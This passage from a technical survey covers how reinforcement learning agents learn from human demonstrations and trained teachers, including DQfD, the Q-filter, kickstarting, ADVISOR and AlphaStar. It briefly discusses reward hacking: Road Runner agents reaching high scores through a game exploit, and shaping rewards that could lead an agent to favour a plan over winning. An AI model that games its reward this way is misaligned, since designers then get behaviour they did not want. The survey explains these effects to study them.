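| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Enduro | 803 | 135 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline found almost no reward in 200 million steps. DQfD did better, but reached only about a seventh of the human score. In this game and in Pitfall, prioritized replay sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues think this is because the agent kept reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful.

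The team removed individual loss terms from training on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered early scores nearly as much.

They also tested three earlier ways of using demonstrations in these two games. Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start and lets later play overwrite them. Human Experience Replay keeps them and mixes them into every batch. Neither has a supervised loss, and both did much worse than DQfD. The third method, which trains the network to predict the demonstrator's action, came closer. At least with this kind of network, letting the agent see successful play was not enough. Two games are a small sample, though, and later work on robots found a different result.

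### Road Runner

Reinforcement learning agents typically get superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play. The demonstrations contained only human play, and Road Runner had the fewest of any game. DQfD scored higher than the baseline for the first 36 million steps and then finished level with it, at about two and a half times the best human score.

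The demonstrations did not limit the agent to human-level performance. Hester and colleagues did not report whether the agent used the exploit. It probably did, since its score matched that of agents that usually find the exploit, but confirming this would require watching the agent play.

If it did, whether the result is good depends on what the designer wanted. The task reward here was the game score, and by that measure the demonstrations sped up learning without stopping the agent from finding a better policy. A designer who wanted human-like play would see reward hacking that the demonstrations failed to prevent.

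DQfD was unlikely to prevent it. The margin loss applies only to recorded states, so it does not penalize strange behavior elsewhere in the game. The demonstrations influence other states only to the extent that the network treats them as similar to recorded ones, and that influence can be fragile. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same human games with the on-screen score blanked out. When the blanking in the demonstrations differed slightly from the blanking in the agent's own frames, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The Road Runner result is therefore weak evidence about KL penalties, which apply in every state the agent visits.

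### When the demonstrator is wrong

The margin loss favours the demonstrated action whether or not it was a good one, and DQfD never phases it out. Suppose the demonstrated action in some state is worth 1.0, another is worth 1.5, and the agent has tried both. If the squared error of each estimate and the margin loss have equal weight, their sum is smallest when the network estimates 1.5 for the demonstrated action and 1.0 for the better one, so the agent repeats the human's mistake. With these weights, the margin loss reverses the ranking whenever the better action's advantage is smaller than 1. The bias shrinks if the agent's own experience of the state has more weight in training.

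This distorts what the agent learns, even though the reward is unchanged. The Atari scores do not show how often the distortion mattered. In 12 games the baseline beat the best demonstration, so better play than the human's was possible. DQfD also beat the best demonstration in 11 of these games, all except Video Pinball. It scored higher than the baseline in six of the 12 and lower in the other six.

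Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect more directly, in DQfD agents trained on rewards that a second network had learned from comparisons of short clips. In Enduro, where the human played poorly, demonstrations lowered the agent's score, and gradually phasing out the margin loss raised it again. But phasing out the loss weakens the influence of good demonstrations at the same rate as bad ones, and it lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

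Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, argued that DQfD's margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The 14 games in which DQfD did so show that this is not always the case. Their alternative, the Q-filter, decides separately for each demonstrated action whether to imitate it. They used it on a simulated robot arm, whose actions are continuous. One network, the actor, outputs an action π(s), and another, the critic, estimates Q. The imitation loss is

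loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a_E‖² × [1 if Q(s, a_E) > Q(s, π(s)), otherwise 0]

The loss is summed over demonstrated states. It is zero for any state where the critic assigns the actor's action a value at least as high as the human's. In the example above, the agent could take the better action without penalty once the critic had learned both values.

With 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and a reward only for the complete tower, the arm learned to stack three blocks in 99% of attempts. Pure imitation succeeded in 1% of attempts. Imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning also reached only 1%, because the untrained critic gave the pretrained actor a bad training signal that ruined its performance almost immediately. Removing the filter slowed learning on three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers.

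Removing the imitation loss altogether hurt performance more. For towers of four or more blocks, the team gave the agent a shaping reward for each block in place. An agent that had the demonstrations in its buffer but no imitation loss added one block and then stopped, because reaching for the next one risked knocking down blocks that were already earning reward. It never completed a four-block tower. With the imitation loss, the agent got past this local optimum, which the shaping reward had created, and its success rate reached 91%, although the team ran each version only twice.

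The Q-filter relies on the critic's estimates, so a small error early in training can switch off a useful demonstration. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no test with a weight between 0 and 1. They train ten critics and, in one version, set the weight to the estimated probability that the human's action is better than the policy's. If the critics' average estimate for the human's action is 0.5 lower, with a standard deviation of 1 on the difference, the weight is 0.31, while the Q-filter would give 0.

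A second version, which bases the weight on the size of the advantage, stacked two blocks in 92% of attempts. The Q-filter succeeded in 5%, or 14% when it also used ten critics. Nair and colleagues had done far better with the Q-filter on a taller tower, so part of the gap may come from the implementation. The stacking demonstrations all ended in success, which suggests that the Q-filter did worse mainly because it rejected good demonstrated actions. The Q-filter is still a standard baseline for learning from imperfect demonstrations, for example in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026).

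### Keeping the data and dropping the imitation loss

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) returned to the idea of simply mixing old data into training. Its algorithm, RLPD, has no pretraining and no imitation loss, so it avoids the bias that such a loss introduces. Half of every training batch comes from the old data and half from the agent's own experience.

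This brings back the problem of ungrounded values, which RLPD handles with layer normalization. The critic rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed overall size before its last layer, so that

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where w is the last layer's weights. An untried action may still get too high a value, but the value can't run away. The agent then tries the action, and the real outcome corrects the estimate. DQfD's margin loss pushes all untried actions down, including good ones, while layer normalization only limits how wrong their values can be.

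The difference was clearest on three tasks with a simulated robot hand, for which the team kept only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD beat earlier methods on these tasks, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of them. RLPD also uses ten critics and many updates per step of experience, which may help explain why plain data mixing worked here but failed on Atari. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

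*Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (Dong, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to steer exploration. Agents usually explore by adding random noise to their actions. This method trains a network to shape that noise so that, in each state, it is more likely to turn the agent's action into something the demonstrator did. The noise fades over time or stops once the agent succeeds often enough, and no loss penalizes the policy for differing from the demonstrator. On seven simulated tasks, the method matched or beat RLPD, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

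Without an imitation loss, though, an agent may take a long time to match a policy that simply copies the demonstrator. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) tested robots that worked from camera images. Policies trained by imitation lifted an object in 60% of attempts and moved a can in 45%. RLPD scored zero on both tasks throughout training. The paper's method, which extracts Q-values from the imitation policy, reached 100% and 73%.

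*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) therefore went back to pretraining and an explicit anchor. It keeps the half-and-half batches, pretrains both the actor and the critic, and adds a KL term that holds the actor near the imitation policy. The network is designed so that the imitation policy spreads its probability widely in states unlike the demonstrations, so the KL term favours no particular action there. This is meant to avoid the overconfident reference policies that ruined Rudner and colleagues' door-opening agents. The method set new records on several sets of simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards.

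*Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared many combinations of these techniques on simulated tasks with cubes. Mixing demonstrations into the training data helped most reliably, and it worked best when combined with a policy pretrained by imitation. On harder tasks, mixing in demonstrations helped less and adding an imitation loss helped more. The demonstrations came from the best episodes of an agent that had already mastered each task, so an agent trained with the imitation loss had few mistakes to copy.

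## Kickstarting a new agent from a trained teacher

A recorded demonstration shows what an expert did only in the states the expert reached. A trained policy can give the probability of each action in any state. Researchers who already have an agent for a task can therefore use it as the reference policy for a new agent, in any state the new agent reaches. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calling the old agent the teacher and the new one the student.

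Researchers developed kickstarting to avoid training from scratch, which took billions of video frames, every time they changed a network's design. They can't copy weights into a network of a different shape, but they can compare the action probabilities of any two networks that choose among the same actions. Kickstarting doubled the imitation policy's score in the NetHack experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues.

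It builds on policy distillation, in which a student learns only to predict a teacher's action probabilities. In the version that Rusu and colleagues published in 2015, the teacher played and the student learned from the teacher's games. In kickstarting, the student plays, and it also learns from the task reward. Its loss in each state s is

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × H(π_teacher ‖ π_student)

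where H is the cross-entropy, a sum over the possible actions a:

H(π_teacher ‖ π_student) = −Σ π_teacher(a|s) log π_student(a|s)

Suppose the teacher goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.69 if the student picks at random and reaches its minimum, 0.33, if the student matches the teacher. The cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so the term has the same effect as a forward KL loss.

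### How quickly to let go of the teacher

The weight λ changes during training. Schmitt and colleagues set it by population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. From time to time, the software compares each agent's task score with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent's score is clearly higher, the software copies that agent's network weights and settings, including λ and the learning rate, to the first agent. It also makes small random changes to the settings. A value of λ therefore spreads only while the agents that use it do well on the task.

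The team tested kickstarting on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, including mazes, foraging, laser tag and experiments from cognitive psychology. A score of 100 on a task matches human performance. The team capped each task's score at 100 before averaging, so that superhuman reaction times in a few games could not offset failures elsewhere. The teacher was a small network with 2 convolutional layers, which process images, and the student was a large one with 15.

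| Training | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small agent from scratch (the teacher) | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Kickstarted, λ constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Kickstarted, λ constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Kickstarted, λ set by population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
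| Kickstarted, λ from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

After a billion frames, all the kickstarted agents were well ahead of the large agent trained from scratch, but it was impossible to tell from their scores which schedule would do best. They had also roughly reached the teacher's final score, so they had little left to learn from it. With a constant weight, the student gained only about one point in the next nine billion frames, because the loss kept it close to the teacher's policy, which it had the capacity to beat.

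Fading the loss out let the student stop imitating the teacher, but fading it slowly lowered the final score. The slowest schedule ended at 50.3, which is 1.6 points below training from scratch, even though the student trained without the teacher for its last six billion frames. Each score averages the three best agents in a population, so that gap could be chance. The gap of about ten points between the slowest schedule and the best ones is less likely to be. Population-based training cut the loss's weight to almost nothing by two billion frames and came within four points of the best hand-made schedule, without a separate run for each candidate schedule.

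Kickstarting reduced training by the largest proportion early on. To reach a score of 30, the student needed about 13% as many frames as the large agent trained from scratch (0.13 billion instead of 0.99 billion). To reach 50, it needed about 65% as many (5.31 billion instead of 8.14 billion). These figures exclude the teacher's own 10 billion frames, so the method saves computation only when the teacher already exists or can serve many students.

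A student trained with a constant weight can still outperform its teacher. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) combined a teacher loss of constant weight with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on 19 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. On average, students larger than their teachers scored 1.14 times as much as the teachers. But students trained on the teacher loss alone reached 1.07 times, so the task reward accounts for only about half of the gain. On four Atari games, lower weights produced better students, as the DMLab results suggest.

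Later systems mostly phase the teacher out. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent used a KL loss toward a smaller teacher only early in its training. The pattern also holds for language models. *RetireOPD* (2026) found that a large fixed weight gave the fastest early progress but a lower final success rate. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) got its best results by removing the teacher well before the end.

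*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the training algorithm determine when to remove the teacher. A random draw decides whether the teacher or the student controls the agent for each block of a fixed number of steps. If the teacher's blocks earn more reward than the student's, the teacher's share of the blocks goes up. The student also imitates the teacher during the teacher's blocks.

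A small penalty for using the teacher is essential. Without it, the teacher's share would stop falling once the student matched the teacher, and the student might never play alone. Across 34 tasks, the teacher's share fell to zero, sooner for weaker teachers, and the students finished at least as well as agents trained without a teacher.

### A teacher for every task

Schmitt and colleagues also trained a separate expert for each DMLab task and used all of them to teach one student. After 10 billion frames, this student scored 73.8, while a student taught by a single small teacher scored 56.9 and an agent trained from scratch scored 51.9. An agent that learned only to copy the experts, with no task reward, did clearly worse, and the gap widened as training went on.

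Population-based training could adjust each teacher's weight separately. One expert had trained on laser tag against a single opponent, but it met that opponent so rarely that it learned almost nothing, and its weight quickly fell to zero. Another expert had learned to play well against three opponents, and the student used that skill to master the single-opponent game, which the first expert could not play. Overall, though, separate weights did barely better than one shared weight that changed over time.

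In one maze task, the agent repeatedly restarts from random places in the same maze and must find the same goal each time. An agent that can't remember the layout scores at most 300. The teacher loss applied only to the student's actions, not to its memory, but the student still learned to remember the maze because it couldn't predict the teacher's moves otherwise.

### What a per-step loss leaves out

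Kickstarting adds a loss at each step, outside the reward. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, asked what such an update actually optimizes. Write ℓ(s) for the student's disagreement with the teacher in state s. A natural aim is to minimize the average total of ℓ over the student's own games. The student can lower this total in two ways: it can act more like the teacher in the states it visits, or it can visit states where the two already agree. The gradient of the total therefore has two parts:

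gradient = average of Σ ∇ℓ(s_t) + average of [Σ ℓ(s_t)] × ∇ log π_student(game)

The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole game under the student's policy. Kickstarting uses only the first part, the change within visited states. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in general, this part alone is not the gradient of any function, so the update does not steadily reduce any quantity.

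The missing part of the gradient is exactly what reinforcement learning would compute for a reward of −ℓ. The paper's second theorem shows that adding −ℓ(s_{t+1}) to the reward at each step t restores a true gradient. The added reward uses the next state because an action can't change the state in which the agent takes it.

Without a task reward, the missing part does little harm. If the student has separate parameters for every state and always gives every action some probability, it still converges to the teacher's policy in every state that the teacher visits. The missing part causes problems when a task reward is added, as a two-move game shows.

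The student first goes left or right, then goes left or right again. It can't tell at the second move which way it went at the first, so it has the same probability of going left in both branches. The task rewards are:

| First move | Second move | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | −1 |
| Left | Right | −2 |
| Right | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | −3 |

The best play is right, then left. The teacher can tell the branches apart, but after a first move to the right it wrongly recommends going right again. Let p be the probability that the student goes right on its first move and q the probability that it goes left on its second. The loss is −4(1 − q) in the right-hand branch and zero elsewhere.

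The average task reward is −2 + q − p + 2pq. Raising p changes it at a rate of 2q − 1, and raising q changes it at a rate of 1 + 2p. The loss applies only in the right-hand branch, which the student reaches with probability p, so it subtracts 4p from the push on q. The two pushes are then

push on p = 2q − 1

push on q = 1 − 2p

Suppose the student starts with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. It often takes the right-hand branch, so the teacher loss dominates and q falls. Once q is below one half, going right first is a poor choice for the task, so p falls too. Once p is below one half, the student seldom incurs the teacher loss, so the task reward pushes q back up. Going right first then becomes a good choice again, p rises, and the cycle repeats. With small enough updates, 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) stays constant, so both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

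The example also illustrates the first theorem. If the update were a true gradient, changing p would affect the update to q as much as changing q affects the update to p. The teacher loss updates q by an amount that depends on p, but it never updates p.

Adding the missing reward gives the student 4(1 − q) for entering the right-hand branch. The push on p becomes 3 − 2q, which is always positive. The student learns to go right, then follows the teacher and goes right again. Training now converges, but to a task reward of −3, the worst in the game. The theorem guarantees that the update follows the gradient of the combined objective, whose optimum differs from the task's.

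Even a constant in the loss matters once it enters the reward. The loss 4q differs from −4(1 − q) only by a constant, so it produces the same per-step updates and the same cycle. As a reward, however, it charges the student for disagreement instead of paying it for agreement, as a KL penalty does. The push on p is then −1 − 2q, and the student avoids the right-hand branch altogether:

| Teacher term | What the student learns | Task reward |
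| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Right, then left | 0 |
| Per-step loss only | Nothing stable | Varies |
| Loss plus a reward for agreement | Right, then right | −3 |
| Loss plus a charge for disagreement | Left, then left | −1 |

A per-step loss changes how the student acts in its current state, while a reward term also changes which states it goes to. Neither gives the best play here, because the teacher is wrong. Reducing the weight to zero removes both the cycle and the distortion, which is another reason to fade out a kickstarting loss. Czarnecki and colleagues add that researchers often shrink the learning rate or stop training early, which can hide such cycles. The same proof applies to the entropy bonus that many agents use.

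They also tested variants of distillation on 1,000 random grid worlds. Students reached the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps when they learned from their own games as when they learned from the teacher's. A confident teacher visits few states, so its games don't show what to do after a mistake. Putting the whole teacher term into the reward made learning very slow when there were thousands of actions, because the estimates became too noisy. The most reliable variant computed the current step's term exactly, by averaging over all actions, and put only the later steps' terms into the reward.

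### Trusting the teacher in some states

A single weight on the imitation loss pushes the student to copy the teacher's good and bad actions equally. If both policies have value estimates, the designer can apply the loss only in states where the teacher's value is higher than the student's. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a student that matches the teacher in all such states is at least as good as the teacher overall. They tested this with teachers whose preferred action they had changed at random in 25% of states. Students that only copied the teacher ended with 2 to 4 points, and adding the task reward raised this to about 6.5. Students trained with the value comparison reached about 7, the teacher's full performance.

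The teacher's value function can also serve as the potential in potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged however bad the teacher is. In a corridor with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other, an agent shaped with a good teacher's values learned faster than one learning alone but much more slowly than one copying the teacher. With a teacher that always walked towards the penalty, every copying method failed, while the shaped agent still learned the task.

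Centa and Preux (2023), in *Soft Action Priors*, trained a network to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each state, so as to reduce the critic's errors in predicting the agent's return. The weight multiplies both the per-step loss and the reward for agreeing with the teacher at the next step. In grid worlds like Czarnecki's, they replaced the teacher's advice with the worst available action in a few states. With only three such states, fixed-weight distillation was worse than having no teacher, while the learned weights still helped. Three is a substantial number here because most of the altered states lay near the best route, which took about ten steps.

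The learned weights separated good advice from bad only modestly. They started at 0.5 and averaged 0.43 in states where the teacher's advice was sound and 0.30 where it had been altered. Weights in states that the student rarely visited stayed near 0.5, which pulled both averages toward that value. Adaptive weights beat training without a teacher on four of five simulated robot tasks, while a fixed weight made no progress on two of the five. The best speed for adjusting the weights still varied by task.

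A teacher can also be a poor guide because it has information the student lacks. In one example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020), an agent faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed code, which the agent must discover, and gives a reward of 1. The other three are shuffled every time, and one gives a reward of 2 while the other two give −2. The teacher can see which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that can't see this can only copy the average of the teacher's choices, so it opens one of the three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. It would do better to learn the code, but it can't learn this by imitation because the teacher never enters the code.

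Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy purely to imitate the teacher from what the student can see. The weight on the imitation loss in each state is

w(s) = exp(−α × KL(π_teacher ‖ π_copy))

and the reinforcement learning loss has weight 1 − w(s). Where the copy predicts the teacher well, the student imitates. At the four doors, the copy gives each of the three doors a probability of one third, so the KL divergence is log 3. With α at 4, the weight is then about 0.01, and the student learns from reward instead.

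Agents trained with ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in this task, while all other methods earned zero or less. In simulated homes, ADVISOR reached a given position in 88% of attempts, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning alone. When searching for objects, it was far ahead after a tenth of the training but finished slightly behind, at 30% against 32%.

ADVISOR fails when the student must depart from the teacher before the teacher's extra knowledge matters. In the Tiger Door maze, a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher sees which is which and walks straight to the goal. The student can find out only by touching a button away from the teacher's route. Until the corridor forks, the student can predict the teacher's moves perfectly, so ADVISOR gives imitation a high weight and the student walks past the button. The weight drops at the fork, but by then the student has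 missed its chance to learn where the goal is. ADVISOR bases each weight on the current state alone, so it does not account for what the student will need to know later.

*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) solved this maze by adding the teacher term to the reward, with one weight for all states. It also trained a second agent on the task reward alone, raising the weight when the student did better than this agent and lowering it otherwise. The student reached the goal every time, even with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time. TGRL and ADVISOR differ both in where the teacher term enters and in how its weight changes, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

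Shenfeld and colleagues also tested TGRL on a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen by touch, with a teacher that knew the pen's exact position. The teacher succeeded in 78% of attempts, TGRL in 73%, pure imitation in 54% and reinforcement learning alone in 47%. The TGRL student learned to feel along the pen with its fingers, which the teacher never needed to do. The method depends on the second agent learning something, because otherwise the guided agent looks better no matter how poor the teacher is. In a maze with lava, where reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, a student trained with a teacher that succeeded 40% of the time reached a 65% success rate.

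Recent systems use simpler tests to decide when to imitate. *TADPO* (2026), a method for off-road driving, copies a teacher's action only if the teacher's return from that point was higher than the student's estimate. *Apprentice* (2026) trains game-playing agents on an expert's choices in states the agents reached. It enforces those choices strictly at critical steps and loosely elsewhere, partly because copying one fixed answer everywhere would remove the variety from the agents' play.

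*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses a large vision-language model as the teacher for a small policy. The teacher is slow and often wrong, so the method queries it only when the student's action probabilities are widely spread. Copying a mistake can concentrate those probabilities on the wrong action, which stops further queries in similar states. To limit this, the method gives more weight to advice that led to higher returns than expected. Until the student has succeeded at least once, however, there are no returns to compare, so it copies good and bad advice almost equally. The student outperformed its teacher on some tasks but gained little where the advice never led to a reward.

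## AlphaStar and the statistics of human StarCraft play

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, with an anchor and shaping rewards, both derived from recordings of human games. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official server, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each use of the human games added to AlphaStar's strength.

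### Why random exploration fails

Each player in StarCraft II starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources to pay for buildings, and the buildings produce soldiers, vehicles and aircraft. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players can see only the parts of the map within sight of their own units.

At each step, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again, which gives about 10²⁶ possible choices. A game takes thousands of steps over roughly ten minutes. The task reward comes only at the end and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount.

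Random play would almost never beat a competent opponent, but exploration also fails for an agent that already plays well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build ground units and fight with them. To switch to aircraft, it must spend resources on a new building and then on the aircraft, and control them differently in battle. Until it can do all of this well, each move towards aircraft weakens its army and makes it lose more games. Reinforcement learning therefore makes those moves rarer, even if an agent that had mastered aircraft would win more often. To discover the better strategy by chance, the agent would have to find the right sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

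*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, states that a system without prior knowledge has "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. Even much smaller StarCraft II tasks are hard to learn from scratch. In *Two-Bridge* (2026), agents trained this way for 10 million steps won few games in most versions of a simplified task, and they made clearer progress only when the navigation goal was nearby.

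### Starting weights, a KL loss and a plan to follow

AlphaStar first used human data for ordinary imitation. The team trained a network for each of the game's three playable races on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by highly rated players, which raised the win rate against the Elite bot, a strong built-in opponent, from 87% to 96%. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which trains agents from recorded games alone, explains that two stages work better than one because better games are more useful to imitate, but a small set of them generalizes poorly. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitation policies played better than 84% of ranked human players on the official server.

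Reinforcement learning started from these weights. AlphaStar trained in a league of agents that played one another. The main agents trained to beat every other agent, while exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters were periodically reset to the imitation weights, so the league kept gaining new opponents that started from human play.

The second use was a KL loss that pulled each agent's action probabilities towards those of the imitation policy. It was an auxiliary loss, as in kickstarting, but Vinyals and colleagues kept it throughout training instead of fading it out. The imitation policy's memory of the game so far complicates the comparison. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a small StarCraft II project, notes that the imitation policy should run through each game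 with its own memory. If it uses the memory of the agent in training instead, that memory may drift into forms the imitation policy has never received as input.

The third use was a summary of one person's game, which Vinyals and colleagues call the statistic z. It has two parts:

- the build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units that the person made
- a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any point in the game

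The network received z as an extra input. During imitation, z came from the same game whose actions the network had to predict, so the network learned to carry out a given plan. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero, so the network also learned to play without a plan.

During reinforcement learning, the software picked a z at random from the human games and rewarded the main agent for following it. Vinyals and colleagues call these rewards pseudo-rewards. One depends on the edit distance between the planned and actual build orders. Another depends on the Hamming distance between the planned and actual records, which is the number of entries where they differ. If the plan includes a Stargate and Void Rays but the agent makes neither, and all other entries match, the Hamming distance is 2.

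### Edit distance on a build order

The edit distance between two lists is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Take the first eight items of a real build order for the Protoss race:

Gateway, Assimilator, Assimilator, Gateway, Cybernetics Core, Stargate, Adept, Adept

Gateways train ground troops such as Adepts, Assimilators collect gas, and a Stargate produces aircraft. Suppose the agent builds only one Assimilator and otherwise keeps to the plan. Everything after the missing item moves up one place, so comparing the lists position by position gives five mismatches. The edit distance is 1, because inserting one Assimilator repairs the list. Edit distance therefore suits build orders, where a small early slip shouldn't count as a failure to follow the rest.

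If the agent instead builds both Assimilators but skips the Stargate, the edit distance is again 1, but the agent can't build the aircraft that the plan is for. Four of the 17 items in the full order are Void Rays, aircraft that only a Stargate can produce. An agent that leaves out the Stargate and all four Void Rays has an edit distance of only 5. It matches 12 of the 17 items without ever trying aircraft, even though the human data was meant to encourage that kind of exploration.

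### How much each use added

Vinyals and colleagues added the uses of human data one at a time and rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale, where a higher rating means more wins. On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's Very Easy bot 418 and its Elite bot 603.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
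| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL loss | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL loss and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot. Imitation produced the largest gain. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation weights added only 84 points, and using the KL loss during that training added another 380. Baker and colleagues later found the same pattern in Minecraft. The plans and their pseudo-rewards added 140 points.

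The team ran these tests on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, no exploiters and at most 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of what a main agent got in the full run. A longer run might have helped the agent without human data, but it was very far behind. The opponents used to set the ratings came from AlphaStar's own training and had started from human play, so the test mainly measures strength against human-like strategies. Because the team added the parts in a fixed order, the 140 points measure what z adds on top of the KL loss, and z could add much more on its own.

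### The goal, the anchor and the shaping

AlphaStar's task reward is the win–loss reward, which Vinyals and colleagues left undiscounted so that it would match the real aim of winning. The KL loss is an anchor that supported exploration and variety. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) instead uses a KL term to match human play more closely, in games that include Diplomacy.

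The pseudo-rewards come from human data, but they are still shaping rewards and can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the agent sees that its planned build order is a bad answer to what the opponent is doing. Abandoning the plan would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and its average task reward from −0.2 to 0.2. If sticking to the plan earns more than 0.4 in pseudo-rewards, the agent gets more total reward by sticking to it, even though it loses more games.

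Rewarding the agent for each reduction in the distance would not remove this problem. Without discounting, those rewards sum to the starting distance minus the final distance. They have the potential form, but the potential is not zero when the game ends, so the guarantee fails and the agent still gains by finishing close to the plan.

Several features of the training limited the damage. Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time. The plan also changed from game to game, so the pseudo-rewards did not favour one build order, as a fixed bonus for aircraft would have done. The network received the plan as an input, so it could learn to follow a given plan without learning to favour that plan in other games. In some training games the agent had no plan and chose its own strategy. Vinyals and colleagues used this unconditioned version for the games against people.

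Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had none of these protections. Its bonus for progress applied in every episode, and no input could switch off the resulting behaviour. AlphaStar's separation was still incomplete because it used the same weights to play with and without a plan, so habits from one kind of game could carry over to the other.

The anchor did not confine AlphaStar to human strategies. In DeepMind's announcement, the professional player Diego Schwimer described its style as "entirely its own".

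### Human habits and superhuman controls

AlphaStar's controls let it select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can't do, and aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than a person could. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". If so, the reference policy prevented behavior that the task reward alone would have allowed, without anyone writing a penalty specifically for it.

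The evidence for this is thin. It rests on the judgement of Dario Wünsch, a professional player who was also a member of the team, and no experiment compared agents with and without human data on this point. To limit speed, the team capped the agent at 22 actions in any five seconds instead of relying on human habits. Raising the cap made the agent weaker in their tests, possibly because it then spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

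A KL loss can discourage unusual speed but doesn't cap it, and later agents without a separate cap give mixed evidence of its effect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *SCC*, trained an agent for the Terran race with a KL loss towards its imitation policy. Its average speed still rose during reinforcement learning, from 250 to about 400 actions a minute. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to top human players, while Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, say that it far exceeds human speed. The agent that Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained in *TStarBot-X* averaged only 202 actions a minute, fewer than AlphaStar.

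### What later StarCraft agents changed

These three teams used much less computing power than DeepMind and kept the imitation weights, the KL loss and z, so their results can't show whether a strong agent could do without any of these components. But the teams did change how much human data they used, when the KL loss applied and how strictly the agents had to follow their plans.

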